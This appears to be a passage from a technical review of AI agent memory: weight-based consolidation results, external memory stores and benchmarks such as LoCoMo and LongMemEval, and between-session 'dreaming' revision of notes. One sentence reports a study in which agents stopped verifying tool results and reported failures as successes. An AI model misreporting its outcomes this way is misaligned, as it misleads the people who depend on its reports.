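| Base model | 73.8% | 68.1% | 42.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5% | 66.4% | 43.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 76.4% | 68.1% | 44.9% |
| OPSD | 76.6% | 67.4% | 45.1% |
| OPSD with added experts | 77.9% | 68.2% | 45.9% |
| Sleep | 79.2% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Sleep without added experts | 78.2% | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Sleep without the imitation reward | 76.8% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
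| Sleep without the reward for meaning | 78.9% | 69.2% | 44.5% |

Adding experts raised the score by about one point in all six comparisons, three with OPSD and three with the sleep method. That consistency makes a real benefit more likely, although one point on the AIME equals less than a third of a problem. The imitation reward added between 1.1 and 2.4 points. The AIME 2025 score rose slightly when Behrouz and colleagues removed the reward for meaning, although they write that every component helps.

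The sleep method was also faster overall. Each training step took about four times as long as in supervised fine-tuning, but supervised fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long in total to reach the same scores. However, these tests measure how well a model learns to solve problems, so they give little evidence about whether it keeps old knowledge.

The few-shot test used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A model with one billion parameters chose how to vary the examples and which settings to use when training on them. Its success rate was 80% with the sleep method and 72.5% with SEAL. With only eight held-out tasks and five attempts at each, those rates are 32 and 29 successes out of 40, and one task could account for the difference. Both papers used only tasks known to be solvable this way, and in Zweiger and colleagues' test a configuration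 designed by people solved all eight.

### Does consolidation prevent forgetting?

The best evidence for consolidation comes from a test with two languages new to the model, Manchu and Kalamang. The model learned to translate each into English from material in its context. When it learned one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains. Hope with consolidation kept more of them, and performance improved with each added stage. With three stages, it did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. After supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot at least one of the languages so badly that it scored lower than with in-context learning.

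Consolidation also helped with class-incremental text classification, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. Hope with consolidation beat both Hope without it and elastic weight consolidation.

Neither comparison includes plain replay, which would mean keeping the material for the first language and mixing some of it into training on the second. This would be simple and require few extra resources, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that it could work well. Until someone makes that comparison, it is unclear whether consolidation is worth its complexity when the old text is still available. The case for consolidation is stronger when the developer cannot keep that text.

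A good starting point for adding documents to a model's weights is therefore to have the model rewrite them in several ways and to mix the results with text like its original training data. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model could already understand each passage in its prompt, so for a small collection, it may be enough to save the text and supply it when needed, without changing the weights.

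## Short-term and long-term memory stores for language-model agents

Most language-model agents remember by saving text and reading it again later. Training the weights on every new fact would be slow, might damage older knowledge, and would mix one user's details into a model that serves everyone. Text in the context window needs no training, but the window has a limited size, every token in it adds to the cost of each answer, and a new session usually starts with an empty one. Developers therefore give agents a memory outside the weights, which typically works in four steps:

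1. **Write.** The program saves something from the session, either the exact words or facts that a language model extracts from them.
2. **Store.** It files each record with a date and usually an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. **Retrieve.** When a request arrives, it searches for the records that match the request best.
4. **Use.** It puts those records into the context, where the model reads them along with the request.

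Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in March and asks for a dinner recipe in June. The agent can fail because it never saved the allergy, because the search doesn't connect allergies with recipes, or because the model doesn't use the record it retrieved. The last failure is common. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, the agent acted on the correct value in only 30 of the 55 difficult episodes in which it had retrieved that value.

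### Two common tests

The 2024 benchmark LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations of around 300 turns each. In *HeLa-Mem*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) count 841 questions that require a single fact, 282 that require combining several, 321 about time and 96 open-domain questions. The other 446 are trick questions.

Some researchers ask a language model to judge whether each answer is right. Others compute F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. F1 can give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference answer is "7 May 2023", the answer "8 May 2023" scores 67%, because two of its three words match.

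A whole LoCoMo conversation is only about 17,000 to 21,000 tokens, so a current model can read all of it at once. LongMemEval, also from 2024, is harder. Each of its 500 questions comes with its own history, and some are about facts that changed during that history. A history has about 50 sessions and 106,000 tokens in the smaller version and about 475 sessions in the larger one, which is too long for the context window of GPT-4o, a model many of these studies use.

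### Separate short-term and long-term stores

Charles Packer and colleagues introduced MemGPT in 2023. It treats the context window as a small, fast memory and keeps two larger stores outside it, one for the full message log and one for documents and notes. When the window is nearly full, the program warns the model, which can save important details by calling a function. The program then replaces the oldest messages with a summary. The model can later search both outside stores and bring text back into the window.

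Packer and colleagues took their division between short-term and long-term stores from computer operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk, though it resembles the division between short-term and long-term memory in psychology.

In LoCoMo results that Zhu and colleagues reproduce, MemGPT used 16,977 tokens per question, while supplying the entire conversation used 16,910. With GPT-4o-mini, MemGPT's F1 was 41.0 on single-fact questions and the full conversation's was 40.4. MemGPT did better on questions about time, scoring 25.5 against 18.4. Because the token counts were so similar, the test is weak evidence of how well MemGPT works when the history is too long for the model's context window.

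LightMem (2025) copies Atkinson and Shiffrin's 1968 model. Its "sensory" stage deletes uninformative words and divides the conversation by topic. Its short-term stage collects the pieces until they reach a set length, then has a language model summarise them. Its long-term stage stores the summaries and updates them offline. LightMem has no equivalent of rehearsal, which in the original model determines how much a person learns.

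LightMem reports better accuracy than rival systems on LongMemEval at a much lower cost. It costs less because it sends a language model less text, less often, an approach that would work just as well without the names borrowed from psychology.

More layers do not reliably improve accuracy. Bering (2026), in *ZenBrain*, describes a memory with seven layers, five of them based on psychological theories. In one LoCoMo test, the layered version had an F1 of 0.058 and a version with a single flat store had 0.059. (The scores are so low because the test compared the retrieved text, rather than a finished answer, with the reference.)

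### Episodic, semantic and procedural stores

Other designs divide long-term memory by type of content. An episodic store might record that a user's flight was cancelled on Tuesday, a semantic store might record that the user prefers trains, and a procedural store might hold the steps for claiming a refund.

*HGP* (2026) describes a memory system for personal devices and tests it by removing one memory store at a time. A language model scored the full system's answers at 7.46. The score fell to 7.09 without episodic memory, 7.23 without semantic memory and 7.31 without procedural memory.

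Removing a store also removes the information in it, so these results show that the information is useful, but not that it needs its own store. To test the division, an experimenter would need to put the same records into one store and search them together. *HGP* makes this comparison and reports that keeping the types apart helped with personalised choices, but Bering's flat store did as well as the layered one. A developer could start with one store and label each record, which makes it easy to try both designs.

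### Forgetting curves

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how quickly he forgot them. He forgot most of the material soon after learning it and the rest more slowly. MemoryBank, which Wanjun Zhong and colleagues published in 2024, applies a simple version of this curve to an agent's records:

*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*)

Here *R* is how well the record is retained, *t* is the time since the agent last used it, and *S* is the record's strength. A new record has a strength of 1. Each time the agent recalls it, *S* rises by 1 and *t* returns to zero. If *t* is in days, *R* for a new record falls to 0.14 after two days. After one recall, *R* falls only to 0.37 over the next two days.

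Three studies suggest that this kind of forgetting adds little accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues removed forgetting from their system, its F1 rose slightly in all four question categories they tested. They point out that conversations in the LoCoMo benchmark may be too short for forgetting to matter. Bering found that removing decay changed retrieval precision by 0.002 and plain retrieval beat both versions.

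In the third study, *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) used artificial conversations to find out which signals separate substantive remarks from filler. Recency was almost useless, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The length of a remark scored 0.77.

Age is a poor guide to which records to delete because facts go out of date at very different rates. A user's allergy may last a lifetime, while their delivery address can change tomorrow. People may benefit from forgetting because it reduces interference between memories, but an agent can keep an old record on disk for almost nothing and not retrieve it. Deleting records makes more sense when the store is too large to search well or when the user asks for it.

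### A graph as a hippocampal index

HippoRAG, which Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues introduced in 2024, borrows the idea that the hippocampus holds an index to memories stored in the neocortex. A language model reads each passage and extracts facts as two things and the relation between them, such as (Marie Curie, worked in, Paris). The things become points in a graph, with the relations as links between them.

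To answer a question, the program finds the people, places and other things named in the question and runs an algorithm called Personalized PageRank from those points. The algorithm models a walker who starts at one of them and, at each step, either follows a random link or jumps back to one of the starting points. Each point's score is the share of time the walker spends there, and the program retrieves the passages whose points score highest.

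Suppose a user asks which researcher at a certain university studies a certain disease. The graph links one researcher to both, a second only to the university and a third only to the disease. If the walker jumps back half the time, the first researcher scores 0.17 and the other two score 0.08 each. HippoRAG can therefore find the right person even if no passage mentions both the university and the disease.

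In HippoRAG's ablation, PageRank found more of the needed passages than methods that used only the things named in the question, or only those things and their direct neighbours. The search through the graph therefore contributes. But Google developed PageRank to rank web pages, and the ablation does not test whether the comparison with the hippocampus helped.

The same group published HippoRAG 2 in 2025 because graph methods, including the original HippoRAG, did worse than ordinary embedding search on simple factual questions. The new version adds whole passages to the graph and uses a language model to discard irrelevant facts before the search. It beat a strong embedding search by about 7% on questions that require linking facts.

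Results for graphs in conversational memory are mixed. In *H-Mem* (2026), removing the graph lowered the score from 55.6 to 52.2, and removing a tree that organised memories by time and meaning lowered it to 49.8. When Kerestecioglu and colleagues added graph search to one of their systems, accuracy on LongMemEval fell from 76.8% to 74.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A graph seems most worth trying when many questions require combining facts from different places.

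### Links strengthened by joint retrieval

In HippoRAG, a link reflects a fact in the text. In HeLa-Mem, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, links also depend on how the agent has used its memories. Each turn of the conversation is a point in a graph, with weak initial links between consecutive turns. After each search, the program updates the strength *w* of a link by

*w* ← (1 − λ) · *w* + η · *c*

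where *c* is 1 if the search retrieved both memories and 0 if it did not. This is Hebb's rule with decay, and joint retrieval takes the place of joint activity. During later searches, a memory that matches the request passes part of its score along its links.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where a user first met the person who influenced their career. One turn names the person and closely matches the question. Another gives the place, a conference, but hardly resembles the question, so ordinary retrieval misses it, while a strong link between the two turns allows it to be retrieved.

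The numbers in this example do not fit the published settings. In the paper, the link has a strength of 0.52, the first turn has a similarity of 0.82, and a tenth of their product passes to the second turn. That would add about 0.04 to the second turn's score, but the example adds 0.36.

These are the F1 scores from HeLa-Mem's ablation with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Several facts | Time | Open-domain | Single fact |
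|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.0 | 46.2 | 29.5 | 45.0 |
| Without forgetting | 36.7 | 46.5 | 30.6 | 45.2 |
| Without passing scores along links | 33.9 | 44.4 | 27.8 | 43.3 |
| Without the summarising agent | 30.2 | 42.2 | 24.5 | 40.5 |

Turning off the links lowered scores by about two points in each category. But this removes both the initial links between consecutive turns and any changes that Hebb's rule made to them. To isolate the rule, Zhu and colleagues would have to freeze the links at their initial strengths. The differences are also small compared with an unexplained gap between two of the paper's tables: the main results list 51.9 for the full system on single-fact questions, almost seven points more than the ablation table lists for the same system.

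Links between memories can help without Hebbian learning. *CueMem* (2026) links conversation turns that are close in time or related in meaning, and its accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 81.1% to 71.4% without these links.

A limited search of systems from 2025 and 2026 found no ablation on real conversations that removes only the Hebbian rule, so how much the rule contributes is still unknown. *H-Mem* removes reinforcement together with two other features. Bering tested a Hebbian rule on its own, but only in simulations and on synthetic data.

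One weakness of the rule is that it strengthens the link between memories that appear together, whether or not they helped. If a search wrongly returns two records, the same mistake becomes more likely. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses a language model to determine which of the retrieved records were relevant and which links to strengthen or weaken. This resembles the move from Hebb's rule to the error-correcting delta rule in linear attention.

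### What plain baselines achieve

An agent with no record of a conversation can only guess at questions about it, so any working memory brings a large gain. The value of a brain-like structure is whatever it adds to a simple memory that uses the same records, the same model and a similar number of tokens. Two comparisons on the smaller version of LongMemEval, both with GPT-4o-mini writing and judging the answers, give an idea of how much that is:

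| System | Zhu and colleagues | Bering |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Plain retrieval by embedding | 61.0% | – |
| MemoryOS (three-level store) | 44.8% | – |
| Mem0 (store of extracted facts) | 53.6% | 47.2% |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 62.6% | 35.4% |
| Letta (successor to MemGPT) | – | 48.4% |
| HeLa-Mem | 65.4% | – |
| ZenBrain's scoring method | – | 47.7% |

In the first comparison, plain retrieval beat MemoryOS by 16 points, although MemoryOS has separate short-term, mid-term and long-term stores. HeLa-Mem beat plain retrieval by 4.4 points. In the second, reading the whole history gave the best accuracy but took about 105,700 tokens per question. With retrieval, ZenBrain, Letta and Mem0 used around 1,000 tokens in the answering step, 99% fewer, but were four or five points less accurate. The three systems had similar accuracy, so their different structures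 made little difference.

Kerestecioglu and colleagues ran the most direct test of brain-inspired features, using GPT-4o. Plain retrieval scored 78.4% on the smaller version of LongMemEval. Five versions used mild settings and added features such as removing near-duplicates, forgetting, and updating memories after recall. They scored between 74.8% and 76.8%, which is within the margin of error of plain retrieval, so these features had no clear effect on accuracy. A version that merged memories heavily scored only 48.4%.

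The mild features can still shrink a store. On a stream of 120,000 events from a software project, they removed 58% of the records. By the test's measure, 97% of the remaining records were worth keeping, compared with 75% when the system kept everything.

Keyword search is another useful baseline. The usual method, BM25, ranks records by the words they share with the request, giving rare words more weight. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested it on facts that change. With a fairly weak language model, answers drifted to outdated values at similar rates, between 61% and 66%, whether the model used BM25, Mem0, a system called StateMem or the whole history.

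An even simpler memory is a folder of files that the agent can search and open. In 2025 Letta, the company that MemGPT's creators founded, put LoCoMo's conversations into files and reported 74.0% accuracy with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0's developers had reported about 68% for the better version of their system and 73% when the model had the whole conversation in its context. Newer agents also use folders. The agent in *RSIAgent* (2026) starts with an empty directory and fills it with notes on what worked and what failed.

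### Why published scores disagree

A-Mem scored 62.6% in one of the two LongMemEval comparisons and 35.4% in the other. Bering switched off A-Mem's step for revising notes with a language model, and stored Mem0's records without first using a model to extract facts. These choices reduce the use of language models, but they also remove much of what distinguishes the two systems.

Mistakes in setting up a rival's system can have an even larger effect. Bering published a correction in October 2026 after finding two such mistakes. One left Letta without an answer to 59 of the 500 questions. The other left Mem0's store uncleared between questions, so 90% of the facts it retrieved came from other users' histories. Fixing the second mistake raised one judge's rating of Mem0's retrieved text from 0.37 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

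Companies have argued over LoCoMo for the same reason. In 2025 Mem0 reported that Zep, a competing product, scored 66%. Zep replied that Mem0 had configured it wrongly and claimed 84%, which it later corrected to 75%. Mem0 put Zep's score at 58% because it disagreed about how to count the trick questions.

Both tests also measure only whether a system can answer questions about old conversations. Some newer tests cover longer periods. In Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, even the best systems scored in the low 20s out of 100 when they had to track information over three months. Other new tests measure whether the agent completes a task, where a bad memory can do more harm than a missing one.

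### When a stored fact stops being true

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent does better with no memory. A simulated agent works through 160 tasks and must choose a tool for each. When a tool succeeds, the agent records it under a key that describes the kind of task. The records are right at first, but later a hidden rule changes which tool works, although the tasks look much the same.

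During this reversal, an agent that kept every record succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. Letting new records overwrite old ones left the success rate at 21%. The agent recorded only successes, and because it kept following the old record, it seldom discovered the tool that now worked.

The TEPA system also counts failures. If a record has been right *s* times and wrong *f* times, TEPA estimates its reliability as

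(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

and withdraws the record if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own, this would be slow. A record with 20 successes would need 49 failures. TEPA therefore also withdraws a record whose recent success rate drops below 34%. Withdrawn records go into an archive, so the agent can use them again if the old conditions return.

With this rule, the agent succeeded on 95% of tasks during the reversal. Without the withdrawal step, it dropped back to 21%. Clearing the memory after failures, a much cruder method, reached 80%.

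The agent in these tests is a simple program, not a language model, so the results show what happens when an agent relies too heavily on its records, but not how often real agents do so. TEPA's advantage also depends on the task. In a test with changing user preferences, its best version did no better overall than having no memory. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) includes a test with simple factual questions. When a language model wrote the answers to these questions, TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 89%, and keeping everything scored 58%. Overwriting works there because the new facts arrive in plain statements.

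Language models can follow outdated records even when their context includes a newer one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the model Qwen2.5 answered 74 questions correctly when its context contained the current fact and some unrelated ones. It answered only 33 correctly when an outdated version of the current fact replaced one of the unrelated facts, although the prompt indicated which version was newer. The later model Qwen3 answered 65 correctly, so newer models may be less affected.

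Outdated memories can also harm an agent's actions. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o had to find its way through a simulated environment with deadly hazards. When it trusted an outdated map, it succeeded in 14% of attempts and died in 74%. With no memory, it succeeded in 29% and died in 28%. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents stopped checking a tool's results once the tool had worked for them. After the tool changed without notice, they reported failures as successes. Checking each result reliably prevented this but required extra calls to the model, while labelling records with the tool's version did not reliably prevent it.

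### Correcting and deleting records

Replacing an outdated record is often not enough, because the agent may have drawn conclusions from it. If a user moves from Paris to Tokyo, a note that they commute by Métro is wrong too. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) corrected the original facts but left such conclusions in memory, and the agent answered 90.7% of questions correctly. Removing the outdated conclusions raised this to 99.6%.

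A language model that updates the store can delete facts it should keep. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model looks at the five stored facts closest to each new statement and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. Only 1.3% of answers were out of date, but no version of 13.3% of the facts could be found, because the model had deleted facts that the new statement did not affect.

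Overwriting can also erase useful evidence of failure. *AMBER* (2026) compared web-browsing agents that rewrite their notes at every step with agents that only add to them. After an invalid action produced an error message, the agents that rewrote their notes repeated the action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for those that only added to them. Here and in TEPA's case, the agent needs evidence that something failed, so a sensible design keeps old records but marks them as superseded and leaves them out of ordinary searches.

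A further remedy is to decide which records to keep based on the results of later tasks that used them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2026) found that errors in stored experience compound as the agent reuses them, and that the later results can serve as labels for the records without separate annotation.

Researchers have paid less attention to these problems than to storing and finding information. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving what an agent knows than on governing, recovering or giving it up. The paper describes its collection as a map of a defined area rather than a complete census, so the finding indicates the field's emphasis but not exact proportions.

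None of the benchmarks in *Harness the Memory* (2026), a broad comparison of memory designs, tests deletion on request either. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that check what an agent still reveals after a deletion and whether it updates facts that depend on a changed one. A developer who promises users that they can delete their data should run a test like this and search the summaries and derived notes, as well as the original records, for any remaining data.

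## Revising an agent's notes between sessions

An agent that is busy with a task has little time to check whether an old note is still true or whether five notes repeat one another. Many developers therefore have a language model revise the notes while the agent is idle, a process that companies now often sell as "dreaming". It usually has four steps:

1. **Log.** The program saves a full record of each session, along with any notes the agent writes.
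2. **Reread.** When the agent is idle, a model reads the notes and some of the logs.
3. **Revise.** It merges duplicates, corrects notes that the logs contradict, and deletes notes that no longer seem useful.
4. **Reload.** The next session starts with the revised notes.

Revising an agent's notes leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas Google's sleep method adds new knowledge to them. According to *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Letta's agents all make small changes to their notes during a task and leave the deeper cleaning for idle time. When Anthropic launched its version, called dreaming, in May 2026, the company said it finds patterns a single agent can't see, such as recurring mistakes (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

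### Thinking before the question arrives

The simplest use of idle time is to prepare for questions about material the model already has. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested this by splitting mathematics problems into a context and a question. Suppose the context is that a bakery sells 40 loaves a day at $3 each and spends $50 a day on ingredients. While idle, the model sees only this context and rewrites it with inferences that might be useful, such as a daily profit of $70. If the question is about a week's profit, the model then only has to multiply by seven.

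The tests used school-level problems and 60 harder ones from the AIME. On both sets, preparation let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the AIME. But five parallel rewrites of the context generally worked better than ten.

Preparation helped most when the model had to answer quickly. When it could reason at length about a school problem, it did slightly better without the prepared text. Lin and colleagues suspect that inferences irrelevant to the question distracted it. Preparation also helped more with questions that were easy to predict from the context, although these were also simpler.

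The fivefold saving excludes the tokens the model uses while idle. To include them, Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting, because fast responses use hardware less efficiently. Under that assumption, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5 when there were ten questions about each context.

That price assumption matters a lot. Suppose an answer takes 500 tokens without preparation and 100 with it, and preparing takes 2,000. If all tokens cost the same, preparation breaks even at five questions. If tokens cost ten times as much while a user waits, one question costs 5,000 units without preparation and 3,000 with it, so preparation saves money from the first question.

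The "sleep" in the name means little more than idle time. Lin and colleagues compare their method to pre-fetching, in which an operating system loads data before a program requests it. They tested it by preparing a fixed context, not by revising notes from many sessions. Letta (2025), the company where some of them worked, released agents that apply the idea to memory and said it expected conversational agents to benefit, but the results it cited came from mathematics.

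### Auto-Dreamer: replacing notes in batches

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model specifically to revise notes. Their system separates the agent that performs the tasks from a writer and a consolidator:

1. After each session, the writer adds notes about it. A note is either a fact about the environment or a procedure, and it links to the log it came from. The writer never looks at existing notes.
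2. After a set number of sessions, between five and ten depending on the environment, the program gathers the notes written since the last revision and any older notes that the agent retrieved in that time.
3. The consolidator reads this batch, searches the other notes, opens the logs behind them, and writes a new set.
4. The program takes the whole old batch out of use and puts the new set in its place.

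If *B* is the store of notes, *R* the selected batch and *S* the replacement, the new store is

*B*\* = (*B* \ *R*) ∪ *S*

where *B* \ *R* means all the notes outside the batch. Many memory systems decide separately whether to edit or delete each note, so a note stays unless the system acts on it. Here, the content of a selected note disappears unless the consolidator writes it again.

In one example, the writer had noted from past tasks that the agent should move an object to the blue box in the living room or the green box in the bathroom. The consolidator replaced these notes with a rule to use whichever container the task names, and added that living things are usually outdoors, in the greenhouse, or in the art studio. The next task was to put a living thing in the red box in the kitchen. The agent failed with the original notes and succeeded with the revised ones.

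Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator by reinforcement learning, with the reward

*r* = *U*(*S*) + α · (*U*(*S*) − *U*(*S* with some notes removed))

where *U* is the agent's average score on a set of tasks when it uses those notes. The program removes notes at random and averages over the results. If the score is 0.6 with all the notes and 0.5 after some are removed, then α = 0.5 gives a reward of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65. Removing one of two duplicate notes hardly changes the score, so duplicates earn no bonus. Removing harmful notes raises the score, which makes the second term negative. When Ye and colleagues left this term out, scores still improved during training, but the store grew rapidly.

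The agent and the writer did not change during training, so any improvement had to come from the consolidator. Ye and colleagues took the division between fast writing and slow consolidation from CLS theory, but they call it "an operational design principle" and make no biological claim about language models.

### What the consolidator added

Ye and colleagues tested the system on streams of tasks, starting with no notes. ScienceWorld consists of science experiments described in text, ALFWorld of household chores, and WebArena of tasks on websites. The rivals included AWM, which stores procedures from successful sessions, and UMEM, which trains its writer by reinforcement learning. These are the success rates:

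| System | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| LightMem | 28.1% | 31.2% | 52.0% |
| AWM | 30.2% | 32.8% | 52.0% |
| UMEM | 34.1% | 58.4% | – |
| Auto-Dreamer, untrained consolidator | 31.4% | 59.2% | 46.6% |
| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1% | 60.2% | 52.3% |

On ScienceWorld, Auto-Dreamer beat UMEM, the strongest rival, by 7 points, with notes that took up about a twelfth as many tokens. But Ye and colleagues had trained their consolidator on ScienceWorld, whereas their version of UMEM had been trained on ALFWorld, so part of the lead may come from that training. On ALFWorld, where UMEM had this advantage, Auto-Dreamer still led by 1.8 points with about a sixth of the memory. This result is encouraging, although the lead amounts to only about five of the 274 tasks.

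The result on WebArena is much weaker. The 0.3-point lead is less than one task out of 117, and AWM's notes were about as short as Auto-Dreamer's. All these scores are single estimates, with no measure of variation between runs. The agent also started each task with at most three retrieved notes, a limit that Ye and colleagues acknowledge favours compact stores.

The untrained consolidator used the same tools and replacement rule as the trained one. It shrank the store to between a sixth and an eleventh of the size the writer alone produced, so the compactness comes mainly from replacing whole batches. Training raised success by 9.7 points on ScienceWorld and 5.7 on WebArena, but only 1.0 on ALFWorld.

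One kind of ALFWorld task is much of the reason that gain was small. The agent had to examine an object under a lamp, so it helped to know where both were. The untrained consolidator kept more of these locations. The trained one replaced them with general advice about light sources, and in one case the agent kept examining the wrong desk. On the other five kinds of task, training raised success by 4.9 points.

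Auto-Dreamer's logs still hold such details, much as the hippocampus does in CLS theory, but only the consolidator is allowed to read them. A natural next experiment would be to let the agent search the logs when its notes are too general.

Ye and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which each method started with notes from the same sessions and could revise them only once. Auto-Dreamer scored 44.3% on ScienceWorld and 72.7% on ALFWorld, 2.3 and 2.6 points ahead of the next-best method on each. Its lead on ScienceWorld was much smaller than when notes accumulated over a long stream of tasks.

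### Building a wiki from 350,000 files

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes larger experiments in which Claude used dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages about what it had learned. The wiki drew on about 350,000 internal files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had acquired. In up to 128 sessions, each continuing from the one before, agents running Claude Opus 5 explored the files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals.

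Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the files and measured what share of the grading criteria the answers met. With the wiki alone, the share rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128. Answers using search alone met 53%, so the finished wiki did not replace search. Answers using both met 61% and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. The 8-point gain would be useful if it is real, but it amounts to the criteria for only about two of the 25 questions.

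A wiki should help most when an answer depends on several documents, and a second test supports this. More than half of its 24 questions about a company merger required information from several files. Answers that used the wiki met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for search alone. In another legal task, where a single document often contained the answer, the wiki brought no clear gain.

These experiments mostly test how well Claude organises other people's documents, but Anthropic defines agent memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience, such as its own tasks and conversations. Company files are probably easier to organise than session logs, which contain abandoned attempts and mistaken guesses.

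Claude sometimes failed to condense its sources when it wrote a wiki. In one case it turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes, so reading the originals would have been quicker. A simple check on the wiki's size would catch this failure.

In a simulated company acquisition, several agents writing at once overwrote one another's entries in a wiki's shared table of contract terms. A legal briefing based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then reviewed the failures and revised its instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms exactly. Coverage improved, but a fair test of the new instructions would need contracts that weren't used to revise them.

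### Correcting a false note in Pokémon

The clearest case of revising an agent's own experience comes from Anthropic's tests with the game *Pokémon Red*. To progress, the player has to cross Mount Moon from west to east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier route.

Claude used a building called the Pokémon Center as a landmark, but its notes placed the building east of Mount Moon instead of west. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded this as done. It then walked off a ledge. Because of the error in its notes, it did this three times before eventually retreating to an earlier town, and it never reached the next city.

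Anthropic then ran a dreaming session on the same notes. Claude compared them with the session logs, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to Mount Moon and reached the city.

This example shows that reviewing a log can reveal a false note, and that correcting the note can change what an agent does. But one example doesn't show how often dreaming finds such errors or introduces new ones. Measuring that would require planting known errors among correct notes, then counting how many errors the revision fixes and how many correct notes it damages.

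Logs are also imperfect evidence because they contain the agent's own statements as well as what it observed. The log of this game includes Claude's false claim that the mountain was behind it, and a consolidator that relied on that claim would confirm the mistake. An old log also can't show what has changed since the session ended.

### How often to revise, and what to keep

Revising the notes after every session gives the consolidator little to compare, while waiting too long gives it more than it can handle. On ScienceWorld, Auto-Dreamer did best when it revised every ten sessions, and worse when it revised after every session or every 20. The interval mattered less on ALFWorld, where revising every five sessions did slightly better than the standard eight. The schedule should therefore depend on how much there is to learn from each session and how much the model can read at once.

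Auto-Dreamer selects new and recently retrieved notes for revision, which is a good starting point. New notes have not been revised yet, and recently retrieved ones are affecting the agent's behaviour. But the rule never selects an old note that the agent fails to find, even if the note is wrong or badly worded. An occasional review of neglected notes would catch these.

Removing outdated notes matters more when the agent retrieves a lot of text. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* found that giving the model Qwen2.5 up to 512 tokens of retrieved evidence instead of 64 lowered its accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the evidence always included the newest fact. Most of the errors were on questions where the evidence also included an outdated version of that fact.

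A revision can also remove evidence that the agent will later need. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval on three benchmarks, using three language models. The memory system scored lower in 90 of the 99 results. The paper also calculated each system's net value, which is the number of questions that only the memory system answered correctly minus the number that only plain retrieval did. A system that gains 12 questions out of 100 and loses 20 has a net value of −8. Some losses occur because a system drops or distorts a detail when it rewrites the history, and searching the rewritten notes cannot recover it.

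Keeping the complete log avoids this. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested an agent that summarises its context but can also search a plain-text log of its whole history. It scored 95–97% on the ContextBench benchmark, while methods that discarded details scored at most 21%. On a series of research questions, it beat summarisation alone by 8.8 points.

Some developers do the opposite. MemexAI, which sells a memory system, excludes logs from dreaming because they can contain sensitive information, accidental wording and one-off debugging. This reduces the risk of turning a passing remark into a lasting note. But a consolidator that reads only notes could not have corrected Claude's mistake about Mount Moon unless another note contradicted it. If privacy allows, it is better to keep the logs for checking, stored separately with a time limit and a way to delete them.

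The best format for the revised notes depends on how the agent will use them. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether an agent could apply a remembered rule or imitate a remembered pattern without a reminder. Separate facts worked better for rules, while summaries of whole blocks of conversation worked better for patterns, because extracting facts discards the form of an example. A consolidator that turns everything into short facts may therefore lose a user's preferred report layout.

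Detailed instructions about what to record can also do harm, and the right amount of instruction depends on the model. In Anthropic's test with database questions, two Claude models lost most of the benefit of having a memory when told to record only their failures. A weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, nearly doubled its score when told to read its notes first and test its explanations for past errors.

A revision should not overwrite the only copy of the notes. According to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, Anthropic's dreaming feature reads an existing store of notes and up to 100 past sessions, then writes its results to a separate store. A developer can test both stores on a few known tasks and go back to the old one if the new one gives worse results.

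### What a revision costs

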